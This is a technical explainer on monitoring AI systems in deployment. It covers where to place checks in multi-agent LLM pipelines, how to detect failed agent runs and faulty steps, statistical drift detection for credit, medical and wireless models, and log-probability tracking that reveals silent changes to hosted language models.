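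Late checks can work well when the checker can test the work and send its findings back for repair. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of checking the work of seven coding models. In the most successful group, a separate model examined the finished work, ran its own tests and returned its findings for repair. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, this raised the share of solved tasks by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points and cost 13% to 25% more. Reminding the agent to check during the work raised the share by 3.5 to 5.4 points. Asking the agent to recheck its own finished work raised it by 0.7 to 6.0 points, and some versions cost 60% to 76% more.

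Code is easier to check late than a financial report. A reviewer can run a finished program and see it fail, but needs Boeing's filings to check a report's figure for what the company spent.

Singh and Pawar also planted every error directly after the first agent, which makes the first handover the best place to look almost by design. In practice, the Analyst can miscalculate and the Writer can invent a cause. Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, use a simple model that includes such errors. Let $m_t$ be the chance that the text is wrong after agent $t$, $g$ the chance that an agent adds a new error, and $\rho$ the share of inherited errors that a handover check catches and stops. Then:

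$$m_{t+1} = g + (1-g)(1-\rho)\,m_t$$

Suppose each of four agents adds an error 5% of the time. Without checks, 18.5% of the reports are wrong. The company can add only one check, which repairs 75% of the errors present. This check lowers the rate to only 15.3% at the first handover, because the three later agents can still make mistakes, but it lowers the rate to 4.6% after the last agent. A check at the end would need to repair only about 17% of the errors to match the one at the first handover.

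If only the first agent makes errors, as in Singh and Pawar's experiment, the result can reverse. A check that repairs 75% of errors at the first handover leaves 1.3% of the reports wrong, compared with 2.5% for an end check that repairs half. The right place for a check depends on where errors arise and how quickly they become hard to detect. Anand and Singh's model treats every text as either right or wrong, and they tested it only on simulated data.

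The numeric checks also had reference answers, which a company using an agent to extract figures would be unlikely to have. It could instead check the agent's claims against the filings with a claim checker, but that would miss some errors and raise false alarms. Many faults, such as an invented cause or an omitted warning, contain no number for a numeric check to match.

Some evidence supports early checks for naturally occurring errors, as opposed to planted ones. In *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026), a program checked algebra steps while a single model was still reasoning and made the model go back when it found a mistake. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for a model with 30 billion parameters, but only from 23.4% to 24.8% for one with 4 billion. The program could act only on steps written in a form it could verify, and it intervened in more than half of the larger model's answers but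 only about a fifth of the smaller one's.

### Detecting that a run has failed

A company has to know that something went wrong before it can look for the faulty step. An agent can stop before the task is done, report no error and still end with a fluent message. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested which signals reveal such failures, using 660 runs in which a small Llama 3.1 model handled simulated requests from airline and shop customers. A run counted as successful only if the database ended in the correct state.

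Their main detector reads the model's activations just before each step. From successful runs only, it calculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each of the $d$ activation values. It then measures how far the activations $h_t$ at step $t$ lie from normal:

$$z_t = \frac{\lVert (h_t-\mu)/\sigma \rVert_2}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The highest $z_t$ in a run is its score. The method needs examples of success but none of failure.

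| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Internal activations | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Distance of the text from successful runs | 0.551 |
| Judge (a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters) | 0.433 |

The judge labelled 99% of the runs as failures. Since 596 of the 660 runs had failed, about nine in ten of its verdicts were right, but they gave almost no help in finding the successes. Its AUROC, calculated from the probability it assigned to each verdict, shows that it ranked the runs slightly worse than chance. The final message did not reliably show whether a run had succeeded, because a successful run could end with the same polite transfer to a human as a run in which the agent had given up. This was one judge with one prompt, so other judges may do better.

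Counting steps requires no access to the model. It did nearly as well as reading activations on airline requests, scoring 0.769 against 0.783, but much worse on shop requests, scoring 0.585 against 0.794. The text signal depended on which model played the customer. In another set of runs, its AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547 when an open model replaced GPT-4o in that role.

The activation score was weaker for the hardest cases, falling to 0.624 among failures without any tool error. At a false alarm rate of 10%, only a quarter of the alerts would be right if 5% of runs failed, and only 6% would be right if 1% failed. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the score to decide which runs people should review first.

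### Finding the step that caused the error

A company that knows where its agents tend to go wrong can put its checks there. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can find where agents go wrong by reading records of past runs. The study collected 693 runs from seven agent systems, and 443 of the runs ended in a plausible but wrong answer. For each of those 443, people marked the responsible step, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have made the final answer right.

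Of the thirteen models that then read the runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. It identified the right step in 41.1% of cases, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. Five proprietary models averaged 54.9% on reasoning errors but only 11.6% on tool-use errors, such as a missing call or a wrong setting.

For three of the models, average accuracy fell from 29.9% on runs of up to five steps to 11.4% on runs of 11 or more. Showing GPT-5 the run one step at a time and asking after each step whether an error had occurred raised its accuracy from 32.7% to 42.7%, but used more than three times as many tokens. This method did not make GPT-5 better at deciding whether the run contained an error at all.

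The collection is harder than ordinary records because Liu and colleagues removed every run on which four models agreed about both the verdict and the responsible step. Those four were among the 13 models tested. Human annotators initially agreed on the responsible step in only 77.9% of cases.

Random guessing is also a weak baseline. On three of Naagarajan and Streif's sets of failed runs, a rule that always named the last step as the faulty one was right 67% to 96% of the time. Most of those agents had given up, and the labels marked the step where they gave up as the failure. When the researchers kept only failures with a step that demonstrably made success impossible, the rule did little better than chance. Anyone who reports a score for finding faulty steps should compare it with the score from always choosing the best fixed position.

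### Placing a limited number of checks

In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) planted faults at every step of more than 100 workflows. Faults at the last step did the most damage, followed by those at the first. Later agents often corrected faults in the middle, although steps that combined several inputs were more vulnerable. Ro and colleagues therefore check the last step, then the first, then the middle steps with the most inputs. With the same budget, this order gave higher accuracy than placing checks at random or at even intervals. Singh and Pawar advise starting at the first handover, but their experiment contained no errors from later agents.

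Input that several agents share is worth checking before any of them reads it. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) introduced false information into six kinds of workflow. Accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points when one agent received the false information and by 16 to 27 points when it was in the shared input.

Giving later agents the original sources may help, but it doesn't replace checking facts. According to *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), an agent can cite the correct evidence in its reasoning and still adopt the previous agent's wrong conclusion.

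Anand and Singh's model also gives a rule for deciding whether a handover check is worth its price. If $\mu$ is the chance that the incoming text is wrong and $\lambda$ is the cost of an error, the price $\kappa$ should satisfy:

$$\kappa \leq \lambda\,(1-g)\,\mu\,\rho$$

Suppose a wrong result costs $200, 10% of incoming texts are wrong, a check catches 75% of them, and the next agent adds an error 5% of the time. The check is worth at most $14.25 per text. The three numeric checks in Singh and Pawar's pipeline together added about 0.9 seconds and made no model calls. Checks that use language models can be far more expensive. In Ro and colleagues' tests, a single check cost up to 53 times as much as the step it examined.

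Suppose the company splits its maintenance assistant into four agents, which find the manual page, work out the settings, write the work order and review it. Before the first agent starts, software can easily remove outdated manuals. The company should compare every number in the finished work order with the current manual and return any mismatch for correction. If it can add another check, a good place is after the second agent, while the settings are still a plain list.

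Checks can also make the output worse. In Singh and Pawar's experiment, the quality score was 3.93 with handover checks, 0.51 lower than the 4.44 with the end check. But the end check changed nothing, so its reports should have been as good as those from the pipeline without checks, which scored 4.16. Because those two scores differed by 0.28, it is uncertain how much the handover checks lowered quality. The score also measured only internal consistency, so a fluent report built on a false figure could get full marks.

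Only one of the 266 flags fell on a correct figure, but some of the damage was real because in 87 cases the next agent removed the wrong figure without putting the right one in its place. Singh and Pawar suggest giving the agent the correct value directly instead of a note about the error. If the assistant can't find the right torque, it should leave a visible gap in the work order and name the manual page, so the technician knows to look it up.

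## Detecting drift in a predictive model's inputs, internal signals and errors

The checks described so far assess a model, or one run of it, at a single moment. A predictive model can pass them all and still get worse after release, because it receives different cases or because the same kind of case starts to have different outcomes. Operators can look for drift in the model's inputs, its activations or scores, and its errors. Errors give the most direct evidence but are usually the last to become available.

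### The procedure

For its credit model, the lender would take five steps:

1. **Choose a reference period and a window.** The reference should be a period for which the lender has outcomes and knows that the model worked well. It should not be the training data, because models tend to be overconfident on records they have already seen. The window is the batch of new applications to compare with it, such as one month's. A reference that moves forward each month can miss slow drift, since every month resembles the one before.
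2. **Test the inputs.** Compare the distribution of each feature in the window with its distribution in the reference.
3. **Test the internal signals.** Compare the model's scores in the same way, or its activations if it is a neural network.
4. **Estimate performance without outcomes.** Use the model's own probabilities to estimate how many of its predictions are right.
5. **Measure the real errors when outcomes arrive.** Record the error rate for each window, and separately for each group of applicants.

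### Two tests for the inputs

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares two samples of a numerical feature. Let $F_{\text{ref}}(x)$ be the share of reference cases with a value of at most $x$, and $F_{\text{new}}(x)$ the same share in the new window. The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

$$D = \max_x \left|F_{\text{ref}}(x) - F_{\text{new}}(x)\right|$$

Suppose 30% of applicants in the reference earned $40,000 or less, compared with 38% now, and the gap is smaller at every other income. Then $D = 0.08$. With $n$ reference cases and $m$ new ones, a gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds roughly:

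$$1.36\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}$$

This threshold is 0.061 for two samples of 1,000 and 0.086 for two samples of 500. The same change in incomes could therefore raise an alarm at a large lender but not at a small one.

The population stability index (PSI), which banks use widely, measures the size of a change instead of its statistical significance. The lender divides a feature into categories or ranges and compares the share $p_i$ of reference cases in each with the share $q_i$ of new cases:

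$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

A common rule of thumb is to investigate values above 0.1. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) gives 0.2 as the usual threshold for a significant shift in financial services and points out that such rules have no theoretical basis or known error rates.

### A quiet index and a falling accuracy

Suppose half the applicants in the reference are salaried and half are self-employed. The model predicts repayment correctly for 95% of the salaried applicants but only 55% of the self-employed, so its overall accuracy is 75%. The next quarter, the split is 40% to 60%:

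$$\text{PSI} = (0.4-0.5)\ln\frac{0.4}{0.5} + (0.6-0.5)\ln\frac{0.6}{0.5} \approx 0.04$$

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.4 \times 0.95 + 0.6 \times 0.55 = 0.71$$

The index stays well below 0.1 while accuracy drops by four points. Two other changes to the same reference show how loosely the index and accuracy are connected:

| | Salaried share | Accuracy, salaried | Accuracy, self-employed | Overall accuracy | PSI |
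|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 95% | 55% | 75% | 0 |
| More self-employed applicants | 40% | 95% | 55% | 71% | 0.04 |
| More salaried applicants | 60% | 95% | 55% | 79% | 0.04 |
| Concept drift | 50% | 75% | 55% | 65% | 0 |

More salaried applicants would raise accuracy by four points and give the same index. In the last row, interest rates have risen and salaried people with large debts now default more often. Accuracy has fallen by ten points, but the applicants look the same as in the reference, so the index is zero and no test of the inputs can detect the change.

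Real data can behave like the second row. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, added random noise to COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending. A test of single features missed a subtle change in age, although the model's false positive rate went up. Tests of single features can also miss a change in how features combine, such as high incomes and high debts occurring together more often. One remedy is to train a classifier to tell reference cases from new ones. If it can do so on cases it has not seen, the inputs have changed.

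### Estimating accuracy before outcomes arrive

A model that gives a loan a 90% chance of repayment expects to be wrong about one such loan in ten. Confidence-based performance estimation adds up these expectations. First, the lender uses past outcomes to calibrate the scores, so that of the loans with a calibrated score of 0.9, about 90% are repaid. Białek, Kuberski and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, give the general formula. For $n$ new cases with calibrated scores $c_i$ and predictions $\hat{y}_i$, the estimate of a performance measure $m$ is:

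$$\hat{m} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[c_i\, m(\hat{y}_i, 1) + (1-c_i)\, m(\hat{y}_i, 0)\right]$$

For accuracy, $m$ is 1 if the prediction matches the outcome and 0 if it doesn't, so each case contributes the probability that its prediction is right. In the lender's example, that probability is 0.95 for salaried applicants and 0.55 for the self-employed. When the split moves to 40/60, the estimate correctly falls to 0.71. It rises to 0.79 when the mix becomes easier to predict. The lender gets these estimates as soon as the applications arrive, and they measure accuracy, which is what it cares about.

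Calibration can fail even when only the inputs drift. Suppose half the applicants who score 0.8 belong to a group in which 90% repay, and half to a group in which 70% repay. If the second group grows to 80% of the applicants with that score, only 74% of all applicants with that score will repay. Białek and colleagues correct for this by training a classifier to distinguish new cases from reference cases. They then give more weight to the reference cases that resemble new ones, and recalibrate the scores. On more than 900 combinations of dataset and model built from US census data, this gave more accurate estimates overall than the other methods they tried.

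The correction assumes that $P(Y \mid X)$ has not changed. In the last row of the table, the model still gives its predictions about salaried applicants a 95% chance of being right, because no outcomes have arrived since rates rose. The estimate stays at 75% while true accuracy is 65%. Białek and colleagues prove that, for measures such as accuracy, the estimate is off by at most the average calibration error. Here the calibration error is 20 points for half of the applicants, or ten points on average, which matches the estimate's error. The guarantee doesn't help the lender much, because measuring the current calibration error requires the outcomes the lender is waiting for.

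*Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) warned that the method captures only changes in performance caused by population shift. Its preliminary tests on other datasets confirmed that estimates were less accurate under concept drift. Solozobov adds that estimates under concept drift are usually too high, which would falsely reassure the lender.

A model can also lose calibration while still ranking cases well. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study of seven models that predict acute kidney injury. Over nine years, the models' ranking of patients by risk stayed about as accurate, but their predicted probabilities drifted away from the actual rates of injury. A hospital that tracked only AUROC would have missed this, and a confidence-based estimate would have used the faulty probabilities.

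Neural networks add another problem because their raw confidence is often too high from the start. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that existing estimators perform poorly on medical images, where disease is rare, and proposed a separate correction for each class. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) found that the plain average of a model's confidence often beat more complex estimators in synthetic experiments, but that the best choice depended heavily on the case.

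### Counting errors as outcomes arrive

Once outcomes arrive, the lender can watch the errors directly. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama and colleagues published in 2004, keeps a running error rate $p_i$ over the first $i$ outcomes and its standard deviation:

$$s_i = \sqrt{\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{i}}$$

It stores the values $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$ from the moment when $p_i + s_i$ was lowest. It then gives a warning or declares drift when the current sum has risen far enough:

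$$\text{warning: } p_i + s_i \geq p_{\min} + 2s_{\min} \qquad \text{drift: } p_i + s_i \geq p_{\min} + 3s_{\min}$$

Suppose the credit model misclassifies 25% of its first 10,000 loans, and the sum is lowest after the last of these. Then $s_{\min}$ is 0.43 percentage points, the warning level is 25.9% and the drift level is 26.3%. If the error rate rises to 29%, as it does with more self-employed applicants, DDM will typically warn after about 1,300 further outcomes and declare drift after about 3,000. DDM is slow because its running error rate includes the first 10,000 loans. Another detector, ADWIN, avoids this by dropping older outcomes when the recent error rate differs too much from the earlier rate.

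According to *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (Panda, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024), tests on a model's inputs are known for raising many false alarms on harmless drift, while detectors based on the model's errors are more robust to it.

Detecting drift from a model's errors is slow because the outcomes must be known first. Solozobov calls the time between a decision and its outcome the blind period, which lasts days or weeks for card fraud and can last years for insurance claims. Banks also test a new model thoroughly before they install it, so six months or more may pass between first suspecting a problem and confirming it. To measure what can be detected during the blind period, Solozobov injected drift into about 590,000 card transactions and simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days. A combination of label-free signals detected the drift every time when the inputs changed, but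 never when only $P(Y \mid X)$ changed.

Early outcomes can also mislead. A loan can default in its third month, but the lender can't count it as repaid until the last payment, so defaults are heavily overrepresented among recent loans with a known outcome. The lender can avoid this by comparing loans at the same age, for example by the share in default six months after approval. Outcomes are also known only for loans the lender granted, so it can't use them to detect a change among applicants it now refuses.

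### Inputs, activations and errors compared at one setting

*Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (Darabi, Jalali and colleagues, November 2026) tested monitors on the inputs, internal signals and errors of the same model. A mobile phone mast must work out how buildings and movement distort a phone's signal. The phone sends pilots, which are signals whose content the mast already knows, and a neural network uses them to estimate the distortion in the rest of the signal.

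The error monitor hides a quarter of the pilots from the network and has it predict them from the rest. It then compares each prediction $\hat{h}_p$ with the measurement $\tilde{h}_p$ that really arrived. Averaged over the $N$ hidden measurements, the error is:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}\left|\hat{h}_p - \tilde{h}_p\right|^2 - \hat{\sigma}^2$$

The last term removes the part of the difference caused by radio noise. Darabi and colleagues set this monitor, an activation test and an input test to a 5% false alarm rate on one familiar type of channel. They then simulated ten types of channel at 13 levels of signal quality. They counted a window as harmful if the network's squared error was at least 1.5 times its squared error on the familiar channel at the same signal quality, and benign if it was at most 1.2 times.

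| Monitor | Alarms in harmful windows | Alarms in benign windows | Share of alarms that are right if 10% of windows are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on hidden pilots | 82% | 9% | 50% |
| Activation drift | 58% | 34% | 16% |
| Input drift | 38% | 31% | 12% |

The last column shows the precision calculated from these rates. Input alarms were almost no better at identifying harm than picking windows at random, which would be right 10% of the time. The activation test raised alarms in 59% of windows from one channel that the network had never seen but handled well. The input test flagged 43% of windows on another harmless channel but only 13% on one where the error had increased severely.

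Averaging each signal over five windows improved the error monitor to 96% and 8%, but raised the other two monitors' alarm rates in benign windows to 60% and 53%. Larger samples make any difference easier to detect, including a harmless one, so a test for novelty still doesn't measure harm when it has more data.

The 5% setting held only on the channel used for calibration, and the other channels had the much higher benign rates shown in the table. A drift threshold set on one quiet period is likely to have a similar problem. All the results come from simulation with a small network.

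The error monitor needs some ground truth, namely pilots with known content and a good estimate of the noise, but it doesn't need the true distortion, which nobody can observe in use. When Darabi and colleagues made the noise estimate 3 decibels too low, the smallest detectable error increase rose from about 1.2 times to more than 3 times the normal level. Few other models have anything like a pilot. Forecasts of the next day's electricity demand can be checked every day, but a lender can't hide part of a loan's outcome and test the model on it. The closest substitute is an early sign such as a missed first payment, but the borrowers who miss it may differ from those who default later.

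An accurate error monitor can still measure the wrong kind of error. Darabi and colleagues used their monitor to switch between the neural network and a conventional method, always choosing the one with the lower error on the hidden pilots. On one schedule of changing channels, switching left errors in 33% to 39% of data blocks, compared with 16% to 17% when the receiver always used the conventional method. The network's mistakes were smaller on average but did more damage to decoding.

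### A fraud detector that declined without detectable concept drift

Input drift can accompany a real loss. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, used the same card transactions as Solozobov but left the data unaltered. He trained an Isolation Forest on the earliest 60% of the transactions. This detector uses no fraud labels and flags transactions that are easy to separate from the rest. He then applied it unchanged to four later windows of 59,054 transactions each.

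Between the first and last windows, the detector's F1 score fell from 0.27 to 0.20, and the area under its precision-recall curve fell by 46%. KS tests flagged between 54% and 70% of the 376 features, but with samples this large, a gap of about 0.006 is enough to be significant at the 5% level. The largest gap in each window, which ranged from 0.157 to 0.225, is better evidence of a substantial change.

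Ozechi tested for concept drift in two ways. The first was to train a classifier to tell later transactions from earlier ones, with and without the fraud label as an input. If $P(Y \mid X)$ had changed, the label should have helped the classifier, but it made no significant difference. The second was to train a random forest to predict fraud and test it on later windows, where its AUROC did not fall significantly. These results show only that Ozechi detected no change in $P(Y \mid X)$. The first test may not be very sensitive, because only about 4% of transactions are fraudulent, so the label can change few of the classifier's guesses.

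The fraud rate also fell from 4.3% to 3.8% between the first and last windows, which by itself lowers F1. If the detector had kept catching the same share of fraud and wrongly flagging the same share of legitimate transactions, its F1 would have fallen from 0.27 to no lower than about 0.24, so most of the decline must have another cause. Retraining recovered little of it, and the best retrained detector reached an F1 of 0.22 in the last window. Fraud may have stood out less from ordinary transactions by then.

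The same drift affected the two models differently, although Ozechi judged them by different measures. When a lender replaces its credit model, an input change that was harmless to the old model may harm the new one.

### Evidence from medical images

Hospitals more often face the opposite case, in which the inputs change but measured performance doesn't. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) examines 239,235 chest X-rays taken in a Canadian hospital system between 2016 and 2020. When COVID-19 arrived, the average AUROC of a classifier that checked each image for 14 findings hardly changed. A test that combined a compressed version of each image with the classifier's outputs did detect the change in the data, though with some delay.

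Kore and colleagues take this as a reason to monitor inputs as well as performance. An alarm about a new disease seems worth having even if the AUROC is stable. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so a stable average doesn't show whether the model was useful for patients who had it. The average also hid larger changes in the scores for individual findings. Still, the alarm came without any measured loss, so someone mainly worried about false alarms could take the same result as a reason not to monitor inputs.

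*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) examines what drift alarms respond to. The researchers altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as adding blur or noise or lowering the resolution, and gave them to two classifiers. To test whether a window of 200 images differed from 200 reference images, they measured the distance between the two sets. They then shuffled the images between the sets 999 times and counted how often the distance was at least as large.

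Tests of the internal activations raised an alarm in 97% of cases and tests of the outputs in 52%. On unaltered images, both raised alarms in 3% to 7% of tests. To learn whether an activation alarm means that the model is affected, Badea and colleagues exploited the last layer, which turns the activations $h$ into output scores $Wh + b$. They found changes $\delta$ for which $W\delta = 0$, so that:

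$$W(h+\delta) + b = Wh + b$$

Such a change shifts the activations without changing any predictions. The activation test detected all six of these changes, while the output test detected none. The results were the same for two other kinds of network.

They also checked which signals could predict the harm from a kind of image change left out of the fitting, with harm measured as the rise in the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. The average shift in the output probabilities predicted this harm with a typical error of 0.007, compared with 0.015 for always guessing the average harm. The activation signals did no better than that guess. When harm was measured as a loss of AUROC instead, an activation signal was the best predictor. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of harm matters before it picks a signal. The two main classifiers were rather weak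 on these images, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71.

*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026), a study of tissue samples, similarly describes input shift as a useful sign that something has changed but not a reliable predictor of whether performance will fall. A shift hurts performance when it moves cases close to the boundary between two diagnoses, but it may do no harm when it moves them away from that boundary.

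### Sample size and repeated testing

Drift is harder to detect in small windows of data. Kore and colleagues gradually raised the share of men among the patients. With 4,000 images, the drift test became significant once they had replaced 40% of the sample with men. With 500 images, it never approached significance, but a small clinic may need months to collect 4,000. Sensitivity also depended on the new patients' age. A 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 triggered an alarm, but it took a 30% increase in those over 65.

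The PSI has the opposite problem, because chance differences between small samples push it up. With $B$ ranges and no drift at all, its average value is about:

$$(B-1)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}\right)$$

With ten ranges and 200 applications in each period, this average is 0.09, so a lender using the usual alarm threshold of 0.1 would get frequent false alarms. With 2,000 applications in each period, the average is 0.009. The false alarm rate at a fixed threshold for the index therefore depends on the number of applications.

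Measuring errors takes many cases too. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, uses a conservative bound that holds for any distribution. With 1,280 labelled cases, it can distinguish a drop in accuracy from chance only if the drop is more than 4.8 points. By the same bound, the lender would need about 1,900 outcomes from each period to confirm its fall from 75% to 71%, whereas an ordinary test of two proportions would need about 670.

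Each additional test raises the chance of a false alarm. If nothing changes, twelve monthly tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm, and testing 20 independent features in a single month has a 64% chance. For many features, the simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction), as in the search for unmentioned biases. However, this makes small changes in any one feature harder to detect.

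Sequential methods are designed for repeated looks at growing data. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), for example, tracks a model's average error since release and raises an alarm only when it exceeds the original level by too much, with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. Darabi and colleagues use an older method, the cumulative sum (CUSUM). It adds up how far each window's error $S_t$ exceeds the normal level $\mu_0$ plus half of the smallest increase $\delta$ that matters:

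$$G_t = \max\left(0,\; G_{t-1} + S_t - \mu_0 - \frac{\delta}{2}\right)$$

Suppose the lender's normal error rate is 25% and the lender wants to detect a rise of four points. A month at 29% adds two points to the sum and a normal month subtracts two, but the sum never falls below zero. If the alarm level is five points, a single month at 29% doesn't raise an alarm, but three in a row do.

The alarm level determines how long the detector runs, on average, between false alarms. Darabi and colleagues met their target in 113 of 135 configurations when they calibrated the level on 100 normal windows, and in all 135 when they used 200 windows and a threshold that allowed for occasional very large errors. A lender with monthly windows would need more than 16 years to collect 200 normal windows, so it would have to use shorter windows or resample its past data, and treat the resulting false alarm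 rate as approximate.

### What input monitoring is good for

Input tests are poor at predicting harm, but they are the only checks that can run in full on the day the data arrive, without outcomes or access to the model. This makes them very effective at catching broken data feeds. If a software update changes the unit of income from dollars to thousands of dollars, the KS statistic for income will be close to 1 in the first batch, months before any loan defaults. Counting missing values and checking the permitted range would catch the same fault with less effort.

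*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* applied control charts, which factories use to detect faulty machines, to a simulated stream of 100 images a day. The charts detected X-rays of other body parts, images of children sent to a model for adults, and a switch to a different source of images. Each of these changes warrants action even if accuracy has not fallen.

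Input tests also help keep error measurements accurate. Suppose the lender reviews a fixed sample each month, half salaried and half self-employed. If the actual split moves to 40/60, the sample will still show 75% accuracy when the true figure is 71%. Kore and colleagues describe the same problem with a sample of male and female patients, and recommend updating the sample when a drift alarm goes off.

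They also suggest buying labels in response to an alarm instead of all the time, which is sensible when labels are expensive. A hospital can ask radiologists to read a few hundred recent images and retrain the model only if its errors have increased. But concept drift may never trigger an alarm, so the hospital should also label a small random sample every month, whatever the input tests show. The lender can't get outcomes early, so after a sharp rise in interest rates it should assume that its confidence-based estimate is too high and tighten its approvals until the first defaults come in.

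## Detecting changes in a hosted language model over time

The lender's credit model stays the same until the lender replaces it. The company that rents a language model for its maintenance assistant can't count on this, because the provider can change the model, or the software around it, without changing its name. Tests for input drift won't reveal such a change, since the technicians may be asking the same questions as before. To detect it, the company has to send the model the same inputs over time and check whether the outputs change.

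### Why one name can stand for different models

Many providers let customers call a model by an alias, which points to whichever version the provider currently recommends. A snapshot identifier instead names one fixed version. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found ten documented releases behind the alias deepseek-chat over nineteen months. All nine providers they studied offered dated or versioned identifiers, but only two published a list of the snapshots their aliases point to.

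Choosing a snapshot removes only one source of change. The provider can still revise its hidden instructions, its safety filters or the rules that send requests to different servers. A host may also store the weights at lower numerical precision (quantization), which saves money and can change the answers. Together AI publishes the precision at which it serves the open model gpt-oss-120b, but Groq, which serves the same model, does not. Customers who want stable answers often set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, to zero. This reduces variation within one snapshot but doesn't prevent the provider from replacing that snapshot.

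Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine providers gave outsiders a way to verify that the system answering their requests is the one described in the published safety tests. The host Replicate comes closest. It labels each deployment with a code calculated from its contents, so a changed deployment gets a different code. The study covered disclosure, so its results don't show how often providers make unannounced changes. Six of the nine have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way, so customers should check the terms before setting up tests.

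Ordinary software monitoring counts failed requests, so it does not detect a change in a model that still returns fluent answers. According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), teams take between a day and several weeks to notice such a change.

Early research relied on benchmarks. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions of ChatGPT on several tasks and found that its behaviour had changed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that this approach takes thousands of queries and that the 2023 study compared openly different versions. The study therefore did not show whether a model can change while its name stays the same.

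### Tracking log probabilities

Chauvin and colleagues propose a much cheaper test. It uses the logarithms of token probabilities, known as log probabilities, and works as follows:

1. **Fix a prompt.** The researchers used the single letter "x". Longer prompts improved detection by only about one percentage point.
2. **Request one token of output.** Along with the token, some interfaces return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest candidates.
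3. **Repeat the request.** The numbers vary slightly between identical requests, because the provider processes each one alongside other customers' requests and on different machines. The examiner therefore collects several responses from a reference period and the same number from a later one.
4. **Average and compare.** For each token $i$, the examiner averages its log probability in each period and takes the difference. The test statistic is the mean size of these differences over all $n$ tokens:

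$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

5. **Run a permutation test.** The examiner pools the responses, splits them at random into two equal sets many times, and recalculates $S$ for each split. The p-value is the share of random splits in which $S$ is at least as large as the real value.

Suppose three tokens have average log probabilities of −0.50, −1.40 and −2.90 in the reference period, and −0.53, −1.36 and −3.22 later. The absolute differences are 0.03, 0.04 and 0.32, so their mean, $S$, is 0.13. If only 4 of 1,000 random splits give an $S$ of at least 0.13, the p-value is 0.004 and the model has probably changed.

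One arbitrary letter can be enough because fine-tuning and quantization usually alter all of a model's weights, which slightly shifts its response to almost any prompt. To measure how small a change the method can detect, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open models, with up to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models for between 1 and 512 steps, deleted some of the weights or added random noise. They then compared log-probability tracking with two rivals:

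| Method | What it compares | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | The text of answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The difference in cost is much clearer than the difference in accuracy, because the accuracy confidence intervals of the first two methods overlap widely. The costs are based on one round of queries an hour, and each comparison used ten rounds from each version. A customer on this budget would therefore need about ten hours to collect enough new data for a full test.

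Tracking had its largest advantage on small changes. It reached an AUROC of 0.9 when the researchers deleted about a thousandth of the weights, whereas the algebra questions reached that score only when they deleted a sixteenth, and Model Equality Testing only when they deleted half. All three methods struggled to detect low-rank fine-tuning, one step of which moved the weights of a small Qwen model about 1/3,000 as far as one step of full fine-tuning.

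### Suspected changes at 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues then queried 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. An hourly test at the 5% level would raise about 440 false alarms a year on an endpoint that never changed, so they used a much stricter rule. They compared each window of 24 responses with the one before it, and flagged a suspected change only when $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

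The researchers found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, and 34 of them affected open-weight models. None affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but none confirmed any. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, although one of them, Nebius, wrote that it makes changes regularly.

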